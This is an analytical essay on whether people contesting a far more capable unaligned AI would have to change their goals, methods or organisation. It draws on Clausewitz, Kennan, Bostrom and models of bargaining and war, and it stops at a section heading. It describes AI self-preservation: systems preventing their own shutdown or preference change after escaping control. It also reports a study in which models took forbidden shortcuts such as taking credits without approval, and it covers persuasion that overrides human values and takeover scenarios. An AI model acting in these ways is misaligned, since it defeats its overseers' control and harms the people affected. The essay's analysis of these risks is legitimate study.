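# Opposing a more capable AI system: whether the contest changes the weaker party's goals and methods

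## What would count as a change of goals, methods or organisation

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence expect a contest between humans and an AI system, in which each side makes a sustained effort to gain influence or resources at the other's expense, with or without violence. They usually picture a system that is far more capable than the people opposing it and unaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Most of the argument is about who would win, but there is a smaller dispute about how the effort would affect the human side. Some think people could hold out only by adopting the system's tactics, organisation or even values, and that a victory won that way might not be worth much. Others think a weaker party can resist and keep its own aims.

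*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public arguments about AI risk, records a line of reasoning from four speakers that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit lesser ones, so humans could not control it, negotiate with it or contest it at all. On this view, the dispute over what a contest does to people hardly arises, because they could not put one up.

### Goals, methods and organisation

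In a hypothetical case, a town of twenty thousand people wants to govern itself. An AI system that nobody can now switch off runs the regional port and the power grid. It is trying to keep increasing traffic through the port, so it is buying up the town's land and water rights. It plans, writes and bargains far better than the town council.

The town's goal is what it wants for its own sake and would pursue if it won, which is for residents to decide the town's affairs. Its methods are what it does to reach that goal, including the restraints it accepts. The council sues, campaigns and raises money, but it does not lie to residents or sabotage the grid. The town's organisation is who decides, who obeys and how the town raises resources, which here means an elected council, open meetings and a property tax.

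A council that starts spreading false rumours about the port has changed its methods. If it hands every decision to one emergency manager, it has changed its organisation. If the town then wins, but the manager prefers to go on ruling and the residents prefer to be ruled, the town's goal has changed too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently ranks one option above another. On that definition, the evidence that the town's goal has changed is what it chooses once it is free to choose, regardless of what it still promises.

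Goals, methods and organisation sometimes overlap. Self-government is itself a form of organisation, so the emergency manager temporarily suspends what the town is fighting for. Residents who value honesty for itself, and not just as sound policy, lose something they wanted as soon as the council lies. These losses set back the town's goal but do not in themselves change it. The goal has changed if residents no longer see the manager's rule as a loss that they want to end.

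### Four claims that need separate evidence

People who warn that resistance corrupts usually make four claims together: that the weaker party must change its methods, that it must change its organisation, that its goals will change as a result, and that it will end up like its rival. Here "must" means that the party will lose if it doesn't change, but it can always refuse and accept the loss. The claim about goals is a prediction about cause and effect, and it needs different evidence.

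Each claim can be true without the next. The town may have to stop trusting phone calls, because the system can imitate any voice, while the same council keeps voting as before. It may have to put one person in charge for six months, and still take the powers back on schedule with its goal unchanged. Or years of siege may leave residents caring only about keeping machines out, so much that they give up elections for a leader who promises that. Their goals would have changed a great deal, but they would still have little in common with a system that wanted port traffic.

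The weaker party can also come to resemble its opponent without changing its goals. The town could become as secretive and acquisitive as its opponent and still hold its elections afterwards. The strategy-stealing assumption is that a similarly sized human group can use an analogue of any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence. It depends on the group being able to share the AI's methods while keeping its own goals.

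### Clausewitz's reciprocal action

The classic reason to expect methods to converge comes from *On War*, by the Prussian general Clausewitz. He defined war as an act of violence intended to compel an opponent to fulfil our will, and derived three "reciprocal actions" from that definition. First, a side that uses force unsparingly gains the upper hand over a side that holds back, so it "dictates the law" to the other, which has to answer in kind. Second, each side must make disarming the other its immediate aim, because an enemy that has not been disarmed may disarm it. Third, each side scales its effort to the other's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treated as the product of available means and strength of will. In pure theory, all three run to an extreme.

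Clausewitz's argument is mostly about methods. A restraint that only one side observes is a handicap. But he also describes a change of goal when he writes that disarming the enemy "takes the place of the final object" and puts it aside. For example, a town that set out to govern itself finds that, while the contest lasts, its working aim is to shut the AI system down.

He then spent much of the same chapter explaining why real wars fall short of this extreme. War would reach it only if it were an isolated act, consisted of a single decision or several simultaneous ones, and produced a complete and final result. In real wars, the two sides know something of each other beforehand, they cannot bring all their forces to bear at once, and the loser often treats defeat as a passing evil. What one side leaves undone out of weakness gives the other a reason to limit its own efforts, so reciprocal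 action can reduce effort as well as increase it. As war moves away from the extreme, the political object again determines how much effort is worth making. Mearsheimer, a realist scholar of international relations, is less optimistic about such limits in *War and International Politics* (2025). He grants that leaders sometimes keep a war limited, but argues that limited wars tend to escalate, and that great powers, whose top goal is survival, will break legal and moral limits when they think their security requires it.

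Whether Clausewitz's brakes on escalation would hold against a much more capable AI system depends on the kind of contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought on which a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would stop anyone from replacing it or altering its preferences once it had escaped control. Such a struggle comes close to the single, final decision that Clausewitz thought unreal, while a long dispute over land, water and votes does not. The analogy is also limited because reciprocal action assumes that each side can answer the other, and the town may be unable to match the system's effort at all. In that case, the pressure to escalate would not help the town decide what to do.

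### Kennan's warning

Clausewitz explained why opponents might fight alike. The best-known warning that they might also become alike is in the Long Telegram, which George Kennan, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, sent to Washington on 22 February 1946. Kennan closed by urging Americans to "cling to our own methods and conceptions of human society". The greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism, he wrote, was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping". His warning covers both methods and something close to goals. Milestone Documents' *George Kennan* interprets it as advice against Soviet tactics, and gives the employment purges of the Red Scare as an example of the mirroring Kennan feared.

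Kennan's advice that the West keep its scruples is awkward to apply to a weaker party. In the same telegram, he judged the Soviets "by far the weaker force" compared with the Western world as a whole, and a stronger side can keep its scruples more easily.

Kennan's own methods also changed, moving a good way towards the Soviet Union's. His telegram had described Soviet policy as running on two planes, an official one and a "subterranean" one for which, as he put it, Moscow admitted no responsibility. Two years later, in *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum*, Kennan (1948) proposed that the United States organise its own political warfare, both overt and covert, including "black" psychological warfare and the encouragement of underground resistance in hostile states. He called political warfare the logical application of Clausewitz's doctrine in time of peace, and its stated purpose was still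 to achieve the nation's existing objectives.

This may not prove that such contests force imitation. In *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*, the historian Sarah-Jane Corke argues that Kennan played a crucial part in creating and expanding American covert operations between 1948 and 1950, and that the shift in strategy owed more to his personality and beliefs than to changes in the international system. If she is right, the rivalry was an occasion for the shift but did not force it.

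Kennan's account of the Soviet leaders suggests that people can keep stating a goal they have stopped pursuing because it is still useful to them. He credited Marxist dogma with a "basic altruism of purpose". But he thought the leaders had sacrificed every ethical value in their methods in the name of that dogma, and now kept it as a fig leaf because they could not do without it.

### Why rivals with different goals want the same things

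Two parties can also come to look alike without imitation or corruption. An instrumental goal is something a party wants only because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they raise the chance of success for many different final goals in many situations. His list includes self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The town wants money, electricity, information and its own survival so that residents can run their affairs, and the AI system wants the same four things for the sake of port traffic. This similarity would appear even if the two had never met, unlike the similarity between states that Kenneth Waltz, the theorist of international politics, attributed to competition.

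Bostrom's list also includes the preservation of final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to guard them while revising its subgoals freely. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal so that others would deal with it. People, though, "often seem happy to let our final goals and values drift", perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. On this account, an AI system might preserve its goals through a contest better than the town preserves its own.

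Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents total ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function (the numbers that rank possible outcomes) at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent drawn this way is more likely than not to pursue it. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One action leads only to the first outcome, and another lets the agent choose between the other two. The agent will take the second action two times in three.

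Tarsney found some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power. He also proved that no convergent goal, including power, ranks every pair of options. Where it gives no ranking, an observer can't predict the agent's choice without knowing its final goals. The claim is a better predictor for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which the town does not have. Bostrom also noted that agents without the technology to gain resources easily may find acquiring them not worth the effort, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. So the argument applies best to the stronger side, and gives much less reason to expect the weaker side to start seeking more power and resources.

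Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom is humble about predicting a superintelligence's ends but not its means. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as conditional and cites the argument that agents with different goals may naturally choose different intermediate strategies. Heylighen rejects the scenario outright, arguing that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive, and that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function.

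*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that most versions of the task forbade, such as taking cloud credits from another team without finance approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical produced no comparable rise. Goals that come from a prompt are evidently enough to produce some of this behaviour, which tells against Heylighen, though it was rare and differed greatly between models. Software agents are very different from a town council, but the result suggests paying more attention to whether the permitted route has closed than to how high the stakes are.

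### What "more capable" means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds advantages specific to software, such as high-bandwidth communication and the ability to run many instances in parallel. It also lists persuasion, deception and programming among the dangerous skills, and suggests that an AI system restricted to short-horizon plans would be safer. Speed is another advantage. In the town's case, the system could write a different letter to every household before the council clerk finished reading the first.

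The capability gap is how much more one side achieves than the other from the same resources, so it is different from a gap in resources. If the town and the system each had a million dollars, the system would achieve more. As Bostrom points out, the value of a resource depends on its possible uses, which depend on technology. The town could own more land and employ more lawyers than its opponent and still lose most of their encounters. Copying involves both capability and resources. Being able to duplicate a skilled worker is a capability, but the number of duplicates running at once depends on how much hardware the system holds.

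A party can close a resource gap by doing more of what it already does, such as raising taxes or adding allies, which is the matching of effort Clausewitz described. Extra effort of the same kind does much less against a capability gap, so the town has to work differently or compete where the gap matters little. This difference is the main support for the claim that the weaker party must change its methods.

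Persuasion is a special case because it could change what the town wants, whereas speed and planning help the system beat the town. *The three main doctrines* reports the fear that manipulation could reliably override human judgment and values, and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The town's goals could then change without any copying or emergency powers, and the residents might sincerely deny that anything had happened.

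### A before-and-after test

If people may not notice a change in their goals, they need a record of those goals from before the contest. The town writes down its aims in terms it can check: council elections the first spring after the system's defeat, meetings open to the public, and the emergency manager out of office. Later it asks whether it would still carry these out if it won. If not, it asks whether the people who wrote the list would endorse the change.

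The test includes a question about endorsement because some changes of goal are welcome. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value that child for its own sake, and so chooses the change in advance. The earlier self has to be the judge, because someone the system has persuaded will approve of the result. But the earlier self also needs to know what the town has learned since. Otherwise the test would count honest changes of mind as value drift, which is change that an earlier self did not choose and would not endorse.

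Any such list will be incomplete. Heylighen argues that most human values are implicit, and retells the story of King Midas, who wished for gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. He also describes how a measure displaces the thing it stood for, as when teachers teach to the test. A town with "hold elections" on its list could satisfy that item by holding elections with only one candidate.

The American colonies left a real list of this kind. On 6 July 1775, the Second Continental Congress explained why the colonists were fighting Britain, in its *Declaration of the Causes and Necessity of Taking up Arms*. "We have not raised armies with ambitious designs of separating from Great Britain," the delegates wrote (reprinted by Alpha History). They promised to lay down their arms once hostilities had ended and the danger of renewal had passed, but Congress declared independence a year later.

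The colonists clearly fail the test of whether they would still carry out their written aims. It is harder to tell whether the delegates of 1775 would have endorsed the change. In the same passage, they wrote that they were fighting for freedom and the protection of property. If they wanted union with Britain as a means to those ends, Congress revised a subgoal, as any sensible agent does. If they valued the union for itself, a year of war had changed their goals. We can't tell from the text which reading is right, partly because Congress wrote it to justify a war in public and partly because the fighting had already begun. A town that wanted a usable baseline would write it before any conflict started, keep it private, and mark which aims it would trade for which others.

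## Deciding whether to fight or to bargain, and what each would cost

A weaker party that knows what it wants to keep has to decide whether to fight for it or make a deal. Both options have downsides, including a change in how the party works. But the party only has this choice if the stronger side has some reason to take it into account.

### When there is anything to decide

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat. For much stronger ones, he thinks that models of strategic conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. There is a wide range in between, where AI systems could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism but would still face hard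 questions about how to deal with people. The AI opponent might be a single agent, many copies of one agent, or a company or government made up of different systems. It would not need a state of its own, since most wars today are civil wars.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider what lies beyond that range. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The chapter on a conflict with such a system is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, opponents have to act before the system exists, for example through laws that restrict AI development. They would then be opposing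 companies and governments, which are no cleverer than they are, so they would mostly not need to worry about having to become like a superior machine.

A reply in Lawfare leaves open whether an unaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. It also discusses what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, which is probably the more useful question here, since Goldstein too gives up on strategy when the capability gap is very large. Whether people fight or bargain matters a great deal if they spend years facing systems of middling power, but hardly matters if they spend only a few weeks.

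### What fighting costs

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because the poorer side has good reason to fight harder, by putting a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out a simple version of his model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, with F1 and F2 being the amounts that go to fighting. What the two sides produce forms a common pot, I, which both try to take. Side 1's share of the pot is F1/(F1 + F2), and side 2 gets the rest. Side 1's share can also be read as its chance of winning the whole pot.

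Suppose the rival (side 1) has 60 units and the weaker party (side 2) has 40, so the pot is I = 100 − F1 − F2. When a side moves one more unit into fighting, its share goes up but the pot shrinks. It stops when the gain and the loss balance. Side 1 reaches that point when F1 equals the amount side 2 gets from the pot, and side 2 reaches it when F2 equals the amount side 1 gets. Both conditions hold only if each side puts 25 units into fighting.

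So the rival spends 42% of its means on fighting and the weaker party spends 62.5%. The pot is 50, and each side gets 25. The paradox is that the weaker party has caught up, but only by losing less than its rival, and together they have used up half of everything they had. Clausewitz thought that in pure theory such mutual adjustment would run to an extreme. In the model it stops when each side has put 25 into fighting, because the resources have another use.

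In that example, the two sides differ in resources but not in capability. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a formula for sides whose fighting effort is not equally effective, which can roughly represent a contest with a more capable AI system. If both sides have 50 units and each unit of the rival's effort counts for a hundred of the weaker party's, the weaker party's share becomes F2/(100F1 + F2), where F1 is the rival's spending on fighting and F2 is the weaker party's. The same balancing conditions as before hold when the weaker party spends ten times as much on fighting as the rival, ten being the square root of a hundred. The weaker party then spends about 45.5 of its 50 units on fighting and ends up with 4.5, while the rival spends 4.5 and ends up with 45.5.

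The weaker party's goals never change in this model, which assumes throughout that each side wants as much income as possible. But about 91% of what the party does is now fighting. If the town from the earlier example were in this position, ninety-one of every hundred hours of public work would go to lawsuits, security and campaigns against the system that runs the port, leaving nine for the schools, the waterworks and council meetings.

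The outcome also depends on how decisive fighting is, which the model represents with an exponent, m. The formula raises each side's effective effort to the power m before comparing the two. A side with a small lead in effort wins nearly everything when m is high, but even a big lead brings only a modest advantage when m is low. The examples so far used m = 1, and the table shows results for other values.

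| Starting position | m | Spent on fighting (rival / weaker party) | Ends up with (rival / weaker party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40, equally effective | 1 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| 60 against 40, equally effective | 4 | 40 / 40 | 10 / 10 |
| 60 against 40, equally effective | 10 | 44 / 40 | 11.5 / 4.4 |
| 50 each, rival 100 times as effective | 0.5 | 5.9 / 27.4 | 54.9 / 11.8 |
| 50 each, rival 100 times as effective | 1 | 4.5 / 45.5 | 45.5 / 4.5 |
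| 50 each, rival 100 times as effective | 2 | 2.8 / 50 | 45.7 / 1.4 |

When the two sides are equally effective, the poorer one ends up with as much as the richer one until m reaches 4, when it is already putting all its resources into the conflict. At m = 10 the rival ends up with about 2.6 times as much as the poorer side, up from 1.5 times at the start. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. Against the far more effective rival, the weaker party does much better at m = 0.5, where it spends just over half its resources and keeps nearly 12. The rival also does better at m = 0.5 than at m = 1, so even the stronger side may have some reason to prefer a less decisive contest. Disputes in courts and elections are probably less decisive than a sudden seizure of the power grid.

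The hundredfold advantage in these examples applies only to fighting, but a more capable system would presumably produce more as well. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when property is insecure, the side that is better at useful work tends to get the smaller share, because it gives up more output for every hour it spends fighting. If the rival is also a hundred times as good at production (with m = 1), the weaker party still does best by putting all 50 units into fighting and producing nothing, but it now profits from doing so. It takes about a tenth of the total output, which is nine times what it could have produced by its own work.

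All of this depends on formulas that, as far as Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew, nobody had tested against real conflicts, so there is no good way to say what m would be in a contest with an AI system. Hirshleifer also pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that success might depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. This matters for a party that would like to stay out of the fight. If it puts no effort into fighting, it loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort at all when the ratio decides, but keeps something when the difference does.

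### What a bargain could be worth

In the example of 60 against 40, both sides would have been better off agreeing on a split than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Since both sides lose something by fighting, there should be some agreement that both would prefer to war.

He gives the example of two sides dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if one side's chance of winning is p and war would cost the two sides c1 and c2 as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer any agreement that gives the first side a share between p − c1 and p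 + c2. The result assumes that there is a true chance of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what is at stake.

If the first side has a 5% chance of winning instead of an even one, war is worth minus $15 to it and $75 to its rival. Both sides still prefer some agreements to war, but these give the weaker side anything from nothing to $25. The upper limit is the expected value of the weaker side's chance of winning ($5) plus what a war would cost the rival ($20). If the rival could fight at no cost, the limit would fall to $5, and it would keep falling as the weaker side's chance of winning fell. Goldstein's ants are in this position.

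A party that only means to bargain still needs to be able to do some damage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe arming as a bargaining tool that can raise a side's share even if nobody ever fights. The town council does not sabotage the grid and may never want to, but the system has more reason to offer the council something if it thinks the council could. Bargaining lets a party avoid the fight, but it may still have to prepare for one, and preparing puts pressure on the same restraints.

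Fearon argued that rational parties miss these agreements mainly because they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to keeping a deal. Goldstein applies this theory to AI under the headings of information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

### Disagreement about who would win

If both sides in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. A smaller disagreement can also rule out a deal. Suppose the town thinks it has an even chance against the system, when its real chance is 5% and the system knows it. The town will demand at least $30, but the system will offer at most $25.

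Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

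A town with one good way of hurting its opponent would have the same problem. It could get a better deal by revealing what it can do, but the system would then prepare for it. The council's open meetings are a liability here because the system can learn from them what the town has and lacks.

Goldstein expects information failures to be especially common between humans and AI systems. A benchmark score does not convert into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between the two sides to learn from. AI systems also often behave unpredictably in new settings and make decisions on a very different timescale from people. He acknowledges that these points show only that the outcome is uncertain, and that two sides can be equally uncertain without disagreeing. He adds that they may disagree because humans and AI systems may analyse the same data differently, each may bluff, and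 people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI system can never be more than an obedient tool will put the human chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so overconfidence and differences in analysis are failures of reasoning. This does not make them less dangerous, and Fearon suspected that limits on reasoning might cause more disagreements about relative power than secret information does.

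Goldstein's remedies are better measurement of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These might help, but better information does not always lead to peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell, another political scientist, notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. After a few years of civil war, he adds, the two sides often understand each other quite well but keep fighting. People who learned exactly what an unaligned system was trying to do might conclude that they could not live with it.

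### Fighting before the balance shifts

A party can be well informed, want peace and still have a reason to attack. Suppose humans and an AI system will divide a pot of 100 this year and another next year. A war this year would decide who gets both pots, and each side would lose 5 in any war. The humans have a 60% chance of winning now but only 5% next year, because the system is improving.

Fighting now is worth 115 to the humans (60% of 200, less 5). If they keep the peace, the most the system can give them this year is the whole first pot of 100. Next year a war would be worth nothing to them (5% of 100, less 5), so the system need not offer them anything if it sets the terms. If the humans set the terms, they can get at most 10, because the system would fight rather than accept less than 90. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 if the system sets next year's terms and 110 if the humans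 do, both less than fighting now.

Some deals would be better than war for both sides. If the humans got 120 over the two years, the system would get 80, which is more than the 75 that a war now is worth to it. But at least 20 of the humans' 120 would have to come out of the second pot, and next year nothing would force the system to hand it over. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Bostrom's agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal would avoid the problem if the other side could verify that it had this goal.

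In this example, a party with peaceful aims strikes first. Fearon emphasises that this can happen without anyone being greedy or mistaken. The declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack.

The humans in the example start out as the stronger side. If they had only a 30% chance of winning this year, fighting would be worth just 55, and the system could easily offer them more than that to keep the peace. But fighting becomes more tempting when more of the future is at stake. With ten pots instead of two, a 30% chance of winning them all is worth 295, while peace is worth at most 150. Powell derives a general rule that patient rivals go to war when the shift in power outweighs what fighting destroys. By that rule, a fall from 60% to 5% is enough to start a war unless the war would destroy more than about 35% of everything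 at stake.

Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In Fearon's more cautious reading of 1914, fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear of decline probably combines with other causes.

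Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts with AI: systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may be used to improve AI systems. A slow shift leaves time to find allies or negotiate, so he proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow. The system might have a reason to accept such limits, since in Fearon's model a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. European states once did something similar by letting rivals take compensating gains.

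Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch, which would leave the AI system weaker from then on, and a right for AI systems to improve themselves, which would soon leave humans facing a stronger opponent. Fearon describes the same difficulty in Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and Finland, though much weaker, ended up in a war that both sides would have liked to avoid. The town would face a similar choice if the system offered a generous price for the only well it did not already own.

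Concessions do not always lead to war, though. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each concession changes the odds only slightly, as one field out of a hundred would, the sides can keep adjusting the terms and never fight. War becomes a danger when a single concession changes the odds sharply, as an off-switch might. Even without a war, the side making the concessions can keep losing ground at every step.

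Powell adds a reason to fight that does not require any shift in power. Staying armed requires spending every year, and a war that removed the threat would end that expense. Setting aside any advantage from attacking first, at least one side will prefer war if it would destroy less than the two sides spend on deterring each other. If each side kept spending 25 out of a joint 100, as in Hirshleifer's model, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed less than half of the total.

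In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about this kind of cost. He wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ready to retaliate against the Soviet Union indefinitely, the expense would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He feared that the country could lose its system of government even while the standoff was working. The United States neither went to war with the Soviet Union nor became a dictatorship, so the pressure he described was real enough to discuss but not strong enough to force either outcome.

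### Limits that both sides recognise

Once a war has begun, the two sides may still keep it limited. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

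Goldstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea that people handle this kind of problem with focal points, stopping places that both sides notice without having to agree on them. Examples include a shoreline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points tend to work when they apply to both sides. For example, each country spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own to protect.

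Many of these limits have no obvious equivalent for an AI system. It may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons may not affect it. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people could not attack it without killing other people. If it has nothing like a hospital, humans cannot offer to spare its hospitals in return for the safety of their own.

Fearon would doubt this argument. Discussing a similar game, in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to, he wrote that communication would seem to solve the problem easily, and he found it far-fetched that two states would fail to avoid war if coordination were their only obstacle. Humans and AI systems can also communicate. But in Goldstein's version, a side that secretly plans an unlimited war also gains from persuading the other to hold back, because its payoff is then 0.3 instead of 0.1. A promise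 of restraint is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Goldstein's point is strongest when the two sides have little reason to believe each other; missing focal points then make the problem of trust worse.

All his proposed solutions would require humans to change something. He suggests keeping civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, publishing lists that match each human city with a computing cluster of equal value, and giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests making them citizens of existing democracies, or helping them found a democratic state, on the grounds that democracies rarely fight one another. For the town, citizenship would be an awkward way to secure peace, because its goal is for the residents to decide its affairs, and a system that could run thousands of copies of itself might soon be most of the electorate.

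### Trading with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and unaligned AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People will want to switch off or reprogram a system that uses resources for purposes they do not share. The system will want to prevent that, which gives people more reason to act quickly.

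They reject two obvious legal responses. Threatening to punish AI systems for harming people would not deter a system that already expects people to shut it down. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not help much either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it, and because any gain to one side from such a right would be a loss to the other.

Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They do not think a contract could forbid an all-out attack, since afterwards there would be nobody left to sue. The purpose is to make small deals possible, such as people supplying computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and over time the expected gains from trade become so much larger than anything a war could bring that attacking is no longer the best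 choice for either side.

Bargaining depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein respond to the worry that human labour will eventually be worth nothing to advanced AI systems by arguing that worthwhile deals will remain possible for much longer than many expect, partly because people may stay better at some valuable activities. Even if they are right, this only postpones the problem. The system must also gain more from buying what people produce than from seizing the resources they use to produce it, which becomes less likely as the capability gap grows.

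The prospect of a long future, which is supposed to favor trade, can also favor war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory may permanently change the two sides' positions, so a party that cares a lot about the future may fight even when a settlement would be better in the short run. Fearon similarly describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again many times does not deter them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein could answer that trade changes what the gunslingers want, since each would lose a customer by shooting, but this works only as long as the customer is worth more to each than the safety gained by shooting him.

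Trade may also feed the power shift that makes deals hard to keep. A system that earns money can buy more hardware, and its human trading partners can see it doing so. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that when the two sides are also fighting over the resources they trade, the extra arming can cost more than the trade is worth. Salib and Goldstein consider their plan second best to delaying powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that governments could enforce a ban effectively around the world.

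The plan is also designed to keep people safe, not to keep them in charge. The town's problem is that people keep selling land and water rights to the system, and secure property rights would protect those purchases. Every sale could leave both the seller and the system better off, and nobody would have a reason to start a war, but the council would have less and less to decide.

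## Choosing between copying the stronger side and fighting differently

A weaker party that decides to resist, or to arm so that it can bargain, can emulate a successful rival by adopting its methods or organisation, or it can look for methods that the rival handles badly. Theorists of international politics have a well-known reason to expect emulation, but weaker parties in past wars and uprisings have often had better odds when they fought differently. Some of what helped them would be missing in a contest with an AI system.

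### Why competitors grow alike

The argument for copying the stronger side starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states holds a monopoly of legitimate force. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz assumes only that each state wants at least to survive. Since nobody else will protect it, each state must provide for its own security, and whatever makes one state safer tends to make its neighbours less safe.

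Suppose one state finds a better way to raise or use an army. Its neighbours can adopt the method, counter it, or risk defeat. States that do nothing lose territory and sometimes disappear, so eventually most of the survivors are doing what works, either because they copied it or because they were already doing it. Waltz concluded in 1979 that "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors" (quoted in Arreguín-Toft, *How the Weak Win Wars*, 2001).

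Waltz was writing there about competition in "the arts and the instruments of force", so the tendency applies most directly to weapons and military doctrine. It may also affect institutions. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz remarks in passing that liberal democracies preparing for a war they fear "begin to look less liberal", and look less liberal still once they are fighting. He offers no measurements, but Eisenhower had the same worry about the standoff with the Soviet Union.

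Waltz's argument mostly leaves final goals aside. He compares his theory to market theory, which predicts how firms respond to competition without explaining what goes on inside them. A charity and a family business that run bakeries on the same street may have to buy the same ovens and charge the same prices, but the charity can still give its profits away. In Waltz's view, the United States and the Soviet Union, both famous for impulsive behaviour, became "wary, alert, cautious, flexible, and forbearing" in crucial cases because each had to deal with the other. Neither adopted the other's ideas about how people should live.

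Competition can still keep a party from pursuing its goals. If matching its rival takes all of the charity's profits, it has nothing to give away, much as the town in Hirshleifer's model had little time left for anything but the contest. Competition can also eliminate the parties that hold a goal. If a hundred towns face systems like the one that runs the port, and only those without open meetings survive, open government disappears from the region even though no town has changed its mind about it.

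Waltz's reasoning also assumes that a party can copy what works. States have often been able to buy each other's rifles and translate each other's drill manuals. The town can see that its opponent makes an offer within seconds of any land coming up for sale, but it may have no way to do the same. If it tries anyway, it will be competing on speed and valuation, where the capability gap matters most. Waltz mentions that states can also respond to a very strong state by pooling their efforts against it. The town could likewise look for allies among its neighbours without becoming more like the system.

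### The record of unequal wars

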